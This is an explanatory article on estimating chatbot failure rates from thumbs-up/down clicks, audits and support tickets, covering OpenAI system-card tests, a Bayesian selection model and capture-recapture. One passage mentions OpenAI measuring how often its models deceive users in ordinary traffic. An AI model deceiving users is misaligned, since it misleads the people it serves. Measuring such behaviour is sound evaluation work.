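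False alarms can have ordinary causes. OpenAI found that one poor score for hateful content in the same card came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations made some answers appear to contain invented facts. Operators who remove names before an audit could have the same problem, because a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a removed name was correct.

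### OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations

Several of OpenAI's 2026 system cards report how a new model does on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a grading model with web access looks for factual errors and measures the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether the new model repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report further results.

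| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Answers contained an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeated the flagged error significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
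| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeated the flagged error significantly less often |

The result for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on whether errors are measured per claim or per answer. OpenAI also says that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, which presumably means 23% fewer errors per claim. The improvement per answer was much smaller because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. About a quarter more would be enough to explain the difference.

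OpenAI warns in the Astra card that these error rates are probably much higher than the true rates in production. The conversations come from the reported group in a two-part audit, and there is no matching sample of unreported conversations.

Suppose 100,000 of the million questions in the invented deployment are hard, and the chatbot fails on 30% of them and about 1.4% of the other 900,000, for a total of 42,800 failures. If users report 7% of failures on both kinds of question, about 2,100 of the 3,000 reported failures come from hard questions. When the operator puts those 3,000 questions to the same chatbot again, it fails on about 21% of them, five times its true failure rate of 4.28%. The chatbot failed on all of them the first time, and it does much better now, although it hasn't changed, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

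Comparing two models on such questions is more reasonable, but it can still favour the newer one. Suppose a new model has the same overall failure rate as the old one but tends to fail on different questions. It might fail on only 4% of the old model's reported failures, while the old model fails on 21% of them when rerun. The new model would then look about five times as reliable. In practice, models probably tend to fail on many of the same questions, so the bias should be smaller. An operator can reduce it by using a third model's reported failures, or by also testing the old model on the new model's reported failures.

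The cards don't report how many of the flags were correct. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always explain OpenAI's evaluations properly. OpenAI has kept using the test, which appears in two cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Flagged conversations are still useful for testing whether a model has stopped making known mistakes. Errors are far more common in them than in randomly chosen conversations, so a test needs fewer conversations to detect an improvement.

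### OpenAI's estimates on ordinary traffic

OpenAI has also measured factual errors on ordinary conversations, which is closer to an audit. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for GPT-5 and older models, gives these rates:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
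| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These models are now old, but the chart shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error. The 4.8% rate is much lower mainly because it counts only major errors, though errors that cluster in the same answers would also reduce it.

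The rates also depend on the test. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking a rate of 7.3% for answers with a major error and 1.1% for wrong claims. If those figures are right, one rate rose by half and the other fell by three-quarters for what was presumably the same model, so the prompts or the grading must have changed. OpenAI announced that answers with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but cautioned that the models that detected the errors can also make mistakes.

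The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra system cards report only the test on flagged conversations. But OpenAI estimates how often its models break content rules or deceive users in ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a uniform random sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy.

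The sample excluded conversations that contained images or other media, as well as all conversations from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The estimates therefore describe only the remaining conversations, and would be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole if the excluded users ask for different things.

OpenAI checked the simulation by running GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done in them. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for content rules and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. This test can't detect labelling mistakes if the same automatic labeller judged both sets of answers. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. By the Rogan-Gladen formula, even a labeller with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 10 in every 100,000 turns, more than the whole estimate for harassment.

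A change in method can also affect the estimate more than a change in model. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated that 56 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy, more than six times its later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with its newer method, it found no significant difference in harassment. OpenAI says the method changed too much for the old estimates to be comparable, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the method.

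A new model can do worse than an older one on difficult tests without appearing worse in ordinary traffic. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately challenging users, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. It plans to investigate the discrepancy. The rise could be specific to difficult conversations, or the trial could have been too small to detect it in ordinary ones.

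OpenAI could presumably calculate a reported share for factual errors. It would have to apply the same definition of error to a random sample of all answers and to the answers users flagged, and count the flagged answers. The cards don't give that count, so outsiders can't do the calculation.

### When a measured share can be reused

Once an operator has measured the reported share, it can estimate next month's failures from reports alone. Suppose the invented chatbot again gives a million answers but gets 6,000 thumbs-down, and a new check finds that precision is still 60%. That makes 3,600 reported failures, and dividing by the reported share of 7% gives about 51,400 failures in total. Because the share could be anywhere from 6% to 9%, the true number could be anywhere from about 41,000 to 62,000.

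This works only if users still report the same share of failures. If the operator had made the thumbs-down button larger that month and the share had risen to 10%, there would have been 36,000 failures, and the estimate would have shown the chatbot getting worse when it had improved.

At a minimum, three things have to stay the same:

- **The interface.** The share from a website with buttons doesn't apply to a phone app where users have to open a menu to find them, or to a voice assistant.
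- **The users.** In the statistics experiment by Li and collaborators, non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, so a launch in a new country could lower the share.
- **The failures.** An overall share applies only while the mix of failures stays about the same.

A new model can change the mix of failures and how easily users notice them, so the operator should repeat the audit after every major model update. The operator also shouldn't use a reported share that another company measured on a different product.

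While conditions are stable, the operator can combine audits. Three monthly audits like the one in the example would narrow the range for the reported share from about 6–9% to 6.3–7.9%. A small monthly check of unreported answers can also warn of a change. Reviewers should normally find about 20 failures in a random sample of 500. Finding 40 would be strong evidence that something had changed, even if the number of complaints had stayed the same. But 25 could easily be chance, so the check would miss a 25% rise in the failure rate in most months.

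## Estimating quality from thumbs without an audit

An audit of 2,500 answers takes more than 400 hours, so operators would like to estimate the failure rate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks instead. Clicks alone aren't enough, because they don't show what users who didn't click thought. Every method that avoids an audit therefore also relies on an assumption about who clicks or on some other evidence.

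### Different failure rates can produce the same clicks

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and gets 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Assume for now that users only give a thumbs-up to good answers and a thumbs-down to failures. A third of the ratings are positive, but the share of good answers could be very different. Each row of this table would produce exactly the same clicks:

| Good answers | Share of good answers that users rate | Share of bad answers that users rate | Response ratio (κ) |
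|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (90%) | 0.56% | 10% | 18 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 3,333 (33%) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1 |

The *response ratio*, written κ, is how many times likelier a user is to give feedback after a bad answer than after a good one. (It has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement between reviewers.)

The operator has two counts but three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. Statisticians call the share of good answers *non-identifiable* because the counts can't determine it. As with thumbs-down alone, collecting more clicks doesn't help.

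A short derivation shows what is missing:

thumbs-up = good answers × response rate after a good answer

thumbs-down = bad answers × response rate after a bad answer

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

good answers ÷ bad answers = κ × (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down)

The left side is the true odds of a good answer. With κ = 18, the odds are 18 × 50 ÷ 100 = 9 to 1, or 90% good. With κ = 2, they are 1 to 1, or 50% good. An operator can therefore calculate quality from the two counts only if they know κ, because different assumed values of κ can give almost any result.

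*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives a formula for the possible range of the share of good answers when the analyst assumes nothing about who responds. The lowest estimate counts all users who gave no rating as dissatisfied, and the highest counts them all as satisfied. In this example, that share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99%.

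### Weighting by topic

Two common methods correct for users rating some topics more than others. *Post-stratification* estimates quality separately within each topic, then averages the results according to each topic's share of all answers. *Inverse-probability weighting* weights each rating by one divided by the chance that such an answer gets rated. If users rate 1% of answers on some topic, each rating there stands for 100 answers. When the analyst estimates that chance separately for each topic, the two methods give the same result.

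In the next example, 9,000 of the 10,000 answers are to simple questions and 1,000 are to hard ones. The chatbot gives good answers to 90% of the simple questions and 40% of the hard ones, or 85% overall.

| How users respond | Simple questions | Hard questions | Positive share of all ratings | Estimate weighted by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They rate 1% of simple answers and 10% of hard ones, good or bad | 81 up, 9 down | 40 up, 60 down | 64% | 85% |
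| The same, but they are three times as likely to rate a bad answer | 81 up, 27 down | 40 up, 180 down | 37% | 69% |

Weighting gives the right answer in the first row, where the only problem is that users rate too many hard questions. In the second row, it removes some of the error, but dissatisfied users are still overrepresented within each topic. Dividing the topics more finely wouldn't fix this if users were still three times as likely to rate bad answers as good ones in every subtopic.

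### A model with assumptions about response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct both problems. Their method works in four steps:

1. Software groups requests with similar meanings into topics.
2. A *selection model* estimates how often users give feedback in each topic.
3. A *quality model* estimates the share of good answers in each topic.
4. The program averages the topics according to their share of all answers.

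Both models are Bayesian, which means they combine the counts with a *prior*, a statement of which values were plausible before anyone saw the data. They are also hierarchical, so they use data from other topics to help estimate quality on a topic with few ratings. If a topic's only two ratings are both thumbs-down, its estimate moves towards the average instead of implying that every answer on that topic was bad.

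The simplest version assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. The more ambitious versions let the two rates differ:

response rate in a topic = quality × rate after a good answer + (1 − quality) × rate after a bad answer

This again leaves two counts and three unknowns in every topic. The preferred version, Hierarchical-Informed, solves this problem with two priors. The first puts the response rate after a good answer at around 7%, with roughly two-thirds of the probability between 4% and 11%. The second puts κ at around 2.5, with a similar share between 1.4 and 4.6. The prior on quality stays vague. Morandi and Viswanathan considered a narrower one but rejected it because it would have built the answer into the model.

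### The test with simulated feedback

To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan needed answers of known quality. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 5,000 prompts and counted answers that scored at least 7 as good, which made the true quality 62.5%.

They then hid the scores and simulated users. For each topic, a program picked a κ between 1 and 10 and a rate between 2% and 12% at which users responded to good answers. The simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, far more than usual in real deployments.

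| Method | What it assumes about responses | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mean | Users who rate are typical | 26% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Users who rate are typical of their topic | 38% | – |
| Basic | The same, with pooling between topics | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Enhanced | Good and bad answers have different response rates, which are the same in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
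| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Both rates vary by topic, with weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Corrected-Global | One quality and two response rates for the whole system | 37% | 19% to 59% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Both rates vary by topic, with informative priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Only the informed model's interval contains the true 62.5%. The Enhanced model is the most misleading, since its interval is just three points wide and its estimate is 22 points too high. It uses the same two response rates for every topic, which gives it enough equations to find a solution. But the simulated users' rates differed between topics, so the solution is wrong.

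The researchers also varied the strength of the bias by changing the highest κ a topic could have. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Highest possible κ | Naive mean | Inverse-probability weighting | Hierarchical-Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model does much better when dissatisfied users respond more often. When they don't, it is the worst of the three, because its prior leads it to correct for a bias that isn't there.

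The researchers repeated the main test 50 times with new response rates. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true quality every time, and the Basic model's never did. But the informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and its central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

### A good fit doesn't make a good estimate

Analysts can't choose between statistical models here by checking how well each one predicts held-out data, as they often do elsewhere, because the data contain only clicks and the analysts want to know about the answers without clicks. In the example with 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, qualities of 90%, 50% and 33% all predict the clicks perfectly.

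The simulation had the same problem. Morandi and Viswanathan compared four models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides each topic's counts in turn and gives a model a higher score the better it predicts them.

| Model | Prediction score | Error in estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical-Informed | −133.6 | 8 points |
| Basic | −134.7 | 26 points |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | −135.1 | 33 points |
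| Enhanced | −220.9 | 22 points |

The first two scores are too close to tell the models apart, although one model's error is more than three times the other's. The Enhanced model predicts the clicks far worse than the Basic model but estimates quality slightly better. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise against choosing a model mainly by its fit, and recommend testing models on simulated data where the true quality is known.

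Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved the general theorem behind this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For every model in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when unhappy users click more, there is a model without that dependence that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the missing values, and we can't tell from the observed data which is right.

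### What the simulation left out

The simulation made the problem easier than it would be for a real operator, because the simulated users, unlike real ones, never clicked the wrong button or misjudged an answer. Real users' ratings can also depend on what they expect. In a 162-participant experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), ratings of a model shifted depending on how a web page had described it beforehand.

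Mistaken clicks can nearly double the estimated failure rate, even when the operator uses the correct κ. In the invented deployment, users gave 5,000 thumbs-down, 2,000 of them on good answers. If they also gave 10,000 thumbs-up, all on good answers, then they rated 7% of the failures and about 1.25% of the good answers, so the true κ is about 5.6. The odds rule then gives 5.6 × 10,000 ÷ 5,000, or about 11 good answers for every failure. That implies a failure rate of 8.2%, compared with the true rate of 4.28%.

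The test also left out 49% of the answers, because the grouping software couldn't assign their prompts to a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan did this deliberately, since topics with very few similar prompts give unreliable estimates. But an operator who did the same would learn only about the more common kinds of request. If a chatbot gave good answers to 90% of the common requests and 70% of the rest, an estimate based on the common ones would be about 10 points too high.

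A more serious problem is that the priors match the simulator more closely than an operator's guesses would usually match real users. The prior for the response rate after good answers is centred on 7%, the average of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. The prior for κ is centred on 2.5, and the simulator's middle value was about 3.2. The spreads are also similar.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the priors. In the main test, users rated 16.7% of answers, and 26.2% of those ratings were thumbs-up, so 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs-up. Dividing this by the assumed response rate of 7% gives an estimated quality of 62%, almost exactly the true value. The odds rule with a κ of 2.5 gives 47%. The informed model's estimate of 55% is about halfway between the two.

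The same division gives about 62% when the highest κ is 3 or 30, because κ doesn't affect how many satisfied users click. The test varied the strength of the bias but not the response rate after good answers, which was the assumption that mattered most. If users had rated only 3.5% of good answers, the number of thumbs-up would have halved, and dividing by 7% would have given a quality of 31%. The full model would probably have been less far off, since it also uses the prior on κ.

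The true quality was 62.5% in every test. A program that ignored the clicks and always printed "35% to 75%" would also have been right in all 50 runs, with intervals of about the same width. The researchers would have to test the method at several levels of quality to show that it can tell a mediocre chatbot from a good one.

### The calibration shortcut

For a new deployment, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the centres of both priors from the dashboard. The operator assumes that about half of the answers are good, which gives two simple rules:

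- the response rate after a good answer is twice the share of answers with a thumbs-up;
- κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up.

In their example, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, so the response rate is 10% and κ is 2. They write that this requires no estimate of average quality.

But putting the second rule into the odds formula gives

(thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up) × (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) = 1

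The odds are 1 to 1, so the estimated quality is 50% whatever the clicks were. The first rule also gives 50%, because it divides a number by twice itself. The shortcut only returns the assumption that half of the answers are good.

Consider a chatbot that answers correctly 95% of the time, with users who rate 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If it gave 100,000 answers, it would get 950 thumbs-up and 250 thumbs-down. The true κ is 5, but the shortcut sets it to 0.26 and puts quality at 50%, so an operator who trusted this estimate would think the chatbot failed ten times as often as it did. The priors allow for some error, but moving κ one standard deviation either way only changes the quality estimate to 35% or 65%. The true κ is almost five standard deviations from the prior's centre.

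Morandi and Viswanathan anticipate the objection that their method is circular. They argue that the starting guess matters little because average quality should be between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than reasonable for any commercial product. In their example, that range implies a response rate after good answers of about 7% to 17% and a κ of about 0.9 to 4.7. They say their priors are wide enough to cover both ranges.

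That is nearly true of the response rate, but a prior centred on a κ of 2 has a one-standard-deviation range of only about 1.1 to 3.6. The range of 30% to 70% is also too narrow for many products. The paper opens with a deployment whose corrected quality was 83%. κ would have to be 38 for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time to get the same clicks.

Once the operator has the two counts, each value of κ corresponds to exactly one value of quality, so a prior on κ is also a prior on quality. This contradicts another part of the defence, which is that the priors describe how users respond and assume nothing about quality. With 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the default prior on κ puts quality at about 56%, with a one-standard-deviation range of 41% to 70%.

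Morandi and Viswanathan also support the prior with industry surveys in which negative feedback was 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive feedback. But these figures are ratios of rating counts, which equal κ only when half of the experiences are good. If 90% are good and negative ratings are twice as common as positive ones, κ is 18.

Their advice on using the model is more cautious than these arguments. They tell operators not to use the default priors blindly, and to check how much the result changes when the priors vary within plausible limits. If the result changes a lot, the clicks don't contain enough information.

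### Response ratios in practice

If κ were similar everywhere, operators could borrow a value from another product. The few available figures suggest that it varies enormously.

One comes from ten chatbots that answered questions from patients with rheumatic diseases in Germany. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, recorded 2,481 likes and 190 dislikes on 6,291 answers. A language model, whose ratings for correctness agreed well with those of two rheumatologists on a sample, judged 79.1% of the answers fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect. Turning the odds rule around gives κ:

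κ = (good answers ÷ bad answers) × (thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up)

The result is about 0.3 if partly correct answers count as failures and 1.2 if they don't. With the default κ of 2.5, an operator would have estimated that 97% of the answers were good, which overstates the chatbots' quality in this case.

These ratios reflect more than willingness to click. Patients may not have recognised incorrect medical advice, and 125 of the 190 dislikes were for insufficient answers. Study volunteers may also have clicked more than ordinary users, since they rated 42.5% of answers.

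On eBay, ratings overstated buyers' satisfaction, the opposite of the bias that Morandi and Viswanathan assume. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins. About 99% of buyers' ratings were positive, but they estimated that only 79% to 82% of buyers were satisfied, depending on the model. In the simpler model, satisfied buyers left feedback 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied ones less than 2% of the time and very dissatisfied ones 41% of the time. Many traders feared that they would get a bad rating in return if they gave one. A later eBay study by Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), *Learning from Online Ratings*, also starts from the finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience.

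| Source of ratings | Positive share of ratings | Estimated or judged quality | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay buyers | 99% | 82% | 0.05 |
| Rheumatology chatbots, partly correct answers count as failures | 93% | 79% | 0.3 |
| Rheumatology chatbots, partly correct answers count as good | 93% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Deployment in Morandi and Viswanathan's opening example | 34% | 83% | 9.5 |

None of these ratios is between 1.5 and 6. The last one is the least certain, partly because differences between topics may explain some of the gap. The example comes from an earlier publication, Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025).

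Response rates can also change within one product when its users change. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can keep the same priors when the model changes, as long as the feedback interface doesn't, but this condition doesn't account for changes in users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a Belgian hospital. During a pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 5.8% of answers (25 positive, 22 negative). After the hospital opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students, users rated under 1% (90 positive, 100 negative).

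Applied to the pilot, the shortcut would give a response rate of about 6% after good answers. In the wider rollout, about 0.45% of answers got a positive rating, assuming one answer for each of the 20,225 user messages. Dividing that 0.45% by 6% would imply that only about 7% of the answers were good. But the mix of positive and negative ratings had barely changed, so the drop in clicks almost certainly came from less enthusiastic users.

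An operator who can't measure κ can still report results for a range of values. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a general version of this approach, in which the unknown chance of being in a sample lies between two fixed limits. With 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, a κ between 0.3 and 10 gives a quality of 13% to 83%. This range is too wide to be much use for managing a product, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single number based on a guess.

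### Replacing the guess with other evidence

Dellarocas and Wood didn't have to guess κ for eBay, because buyers and sellers could rate each other. In their data, 26% of buyers left no rating when the seller left a positive one, compared with 70% when the seller left a negative one. If deals that go badly for one side also tend to go badly for the other, this suggests unhappy buyers often stay silent.

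They proved that such two-sided ratings are enough to calculate the true satisfaction rates if traders either report truthfully or stay silent. Without some restriction of this kind, the rates can't be calculated even with ratings from both sides. Their simpler model also assumes that neither side's decision to rate affects the other's. That was doubtful on eBay, so they built a second model that used the order and timing of the ratings. A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so its operator needs another source of data besides the users' ratings.

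One possibility is to use the conversation itself. Chen and colleagues have a language model read every transcript and record, for example, whether the customer seems satisfied. The model can make mistakes, but among customers with the same true opinion, its labels must be unrelated to whether the customer left a rating.

Suppose a model marks 10% of the answers with a thumbs-up as "user seems unhappy" and 60% of those with a thumbs-down. It marks 15% of all answers. If the condition holds, the same 10% and 60% apply to silent users, so the share of bad answers is

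(15% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 10%

This has the same form as the Rogan-Gladen correction for a checker's mistakes, except that users' ratings replace expert verdicts. One informative signal is enough to calculate the share when there are only two possible opinions, but with a five-star scale it may only narrow the range of possible values. In tests on real customer-service conversations with partly simulated data, Chen and colleagues found that the model's readings narrowed the range by about 89%.

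The condition could easily fail for a chatbot. Users who click thumbs-down may also be more likely to complain in the chat, while other dissatisfied users leave. If the model marked only 30% of the silent users' bad answers, about 25% of answers would have to be bad to produce the same 15% overall, but the formula would still give 10%. Once Chen and colleagues knew a customer's actual rating, their model's readings added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating, but an operator would need to check this for its own users. The method also can't find false answers that users believed, because it measures satisfaction.

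A small audit avoids most of these problems. *Modeling competence development in the presence of selection bias* explains that, for missing data in general, outside information about the missing values is better than a model of why they are missing. For a chatbot, an audit provides that information. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using a small audited sample to measure how much bias remains in their estimate, and an operator can also use the sample to set κ.

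In the example with 10,000 answers, suppose reviewers check 200 at random and find 20 failures. Quality is then about 90%, and κ is 9 × 100 ÷ 50 = 18. The audit's 95% interval for quality is about 85% to 93%, so κ could be anywhere from about 11 to 28, a range that excludes the default of 2.5.

In the invented deployment, the earlier audit found a failure rate of 4.28%. With 10,000 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down, κ is about 11, or 9 to 14 after allowing for the audit's margin of error. κ is about twice the true response ratio of 5.6 because it also corrects for the 2,000 thumbs-down on good answers. The operator can use κ to interpret later clicks as long as users keep making such mistakes at about the same rate.

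Since the audit already gives the failure rate for its own month, κ is useful mainly for later months. Unlike the reported share, it doesn't depend on how often users click overall. Suppose thumbs-down rise to 6,000 the next month, as in the earlier example, and thumbs-up rise to 12,000. The reported share gave about 51,400 failures, but the odds rule still gives 42,800. The odds rule is right if a larger button made everyone click more, but wrong if the operator changes only the thumbs-down button, because that changes κ.

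An operator who wants a quality estimate for each topic also needs a κ for each topic. The UltraFeedback test had 18 topics, and checking 200 answers in each would take 3,600 checks, more than the whole two-part audit. The operator would need fewer checks to measure κ for a few large groups of topics first, and add more groups only if the results differ by more than chance would explain.

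## Comparing reports from two channels

Many operators collect complaints through more than one channel, and they can also use the overlap between two channels to estimate how many failures went unreported. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish she catches have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake has about 500.

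Suppose that in the invented deployment, reviewers confirm 3,000 failures among the answers with a thumbs-down and 400 among the answers with a support ticket, and 80 failures are in both groups. Users therefore gave a thumbs-down to 20% of the failures with tickets. If they were just as likely to give a thumbs-down to failures without tickets, the 3,000 are 20% of all failures, and the total is 15,000.

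This calculation is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

total failures = failures in list 1 × failures in list 2 ÷ failures in both lists

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) derives the formula for the total from the expected overlap between the two lists. If each failure has a probability p₁ of entering list 1 and, independently, p₂ of entering list 2, the overlap should be about total × p₁ × p₂. Replacing each probability with that list's share of the total, and solving for the total, gives (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / overlap.

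The estimator tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. The Chapman estimator reduces this bias:

total failures = (list 1 + 1) × (list 2 + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1

The estimate here is 14,856 failures. The variance formula in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% range of about 12,000 to 17,700. The two lists contain only 3,320 different failures, so more than three-quarters of the estimate is extrapolation.

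### The four assumptions

The formula is valid only under these conditions:

- **A fixed set of failures.** Both lists have to cover the same answers from the same period. A ticket about a voice answer, which has no thumbs buttons, can never match a thumbs-down, so including such tickets makes the estimate too high.
- **Correct matching.** If support staff can't trace 20 of the 80 shared failures to the right answer, the overlap falls to 60 and the estimate rises to 20,000.
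- **Independence.** A failure's presence in one list must not change its chance of being in the other.
- **An equal chance of capture.** Within each list, every failure needs the same chance of being included, and that chance must be above zero.

Poor record-keeping can cause matching errors. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns that the overlap between sources will look too small if a database records only the first source for each event. A support team would create the same problem if it closed duplicate tickets without recording that they had arrived.

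The lists must also contain only real failures. Using all 5,000 thumbs-down instead of the 3,000 confirmed ones would raise the estimate to 25,000, if none of the mistaken clicks matched a ticket.

Independence and equal chances of capture are the assumptions that fail most often, according to a 1995 review by Hook and Regal that *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, discusses. Unequal chances can produce a large error even when the two lists have no direct connection. Suppose 5,000 of 15,000 noticed failures affect paying customers, who are keener to complain:

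| Users | Noticed failures | Thumbs-down | Tickets | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 300 (6%) | 120 | 5,000 |
| Free | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 10 | 10,000 |
| All together | 15,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 130 | about 9,200 |

Calculating the total for each group separately fixes the error, but only if the operator knows which groups differ. It also leaves very few shared failures in each group, so the estimates are imprecise. With 10 shared failures, the 95% range for free users is about 4,300 to 14,100.

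### Failures that neither channel can find

The estimate of 15,000 is close to the 14,980 failures that users noticed, but far below the 42,800 that occurred. Both channels depend on users noticing failures, so the other 27,820 could not appear in either list, and the overlap between the lists contains no information about them.

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) treats this as a general limit of the method, since cases with almost no chance of capture hardly ever appear in the data. Adding a third user channel, such as app reviews, wouldn't help because it would also depend on users noticing the failures. The 95% range of 12,000 to 17,700 accounts only for random variation, so it doesn't address this problem either.

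The estimate of 15,000 noticed failures is still useful if the operator also has an audited total. Dividing it by the audited total of 42,800 suggests that users notice about 35% of failures, though chance error in the two estimates means the share could be anywhere from about 27% to 46%. Dividing the 3,000 failures that got a thumbs-down by 15,000 suggests that users give a thumbs-down to 20% of the failures they notice. At the 35% estimate, a better feedback form would do nothing for the nearly two-thirds of failures that users don't notice.

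### When one channel affects the other

Even the estimate of noticed failures requires the two channels to be independent, which is doubtful when the same people use both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, explains that positive dependence between sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high.

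A link from the thumbs-down form to the support page would make the two channels positively dependent. If it led another 80 users to open a ticket about a failure they had just marked, there would be 480 tickets and 160 shared failures. The estimate would fall from 15,000 to 9,000, even though users had noticed the same number of failures. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second. An operator can mostly avoid the problem by recording how each ticket began and leaving out those that came through the link.

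The two channels are negatively dependent if people who open a ticket tend not to click thumbs-down as well. If half of the 80 users who did both had skipped the thumbs-down, the overlap would be 40 and the estimate about 29,600.

With two lists, the counts can't show whether either kind of dependence exists. A third list allows some checks, but Jones and colleagues found that it could still leave a wide range of estimates. They used lists of people in England with drug problems who had been in treatment, arrested for possession or put on probation. The lists contained 192,551 people in total. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about how the lists were related, fitted the counts perfectly and gave totals of about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, a total experts considered impossible.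 Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

### Pairing users with a detector

An automated detector that reads every answer can find failures that no user noticed. Suppose reviewers remove its false alarms and are left with 10,700 of the 42,800 failures, or a quarter. If the detector is equally good at finding reported and unreported failures, those 10,700 will include about 750 of the 3,000 reported ones. The estimated total is then 3,000 × 10,700 ÷ 750 = 42,800, which matches the true total.

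But a real detector will probably find some kinds of failure more easily than others. The next table again divides the failures into 10,700 obvious ones, of which users report 22%, and 32,100 hidden ones, of which they report 2%. Each of the three detectors finds 10,700 failures in total.

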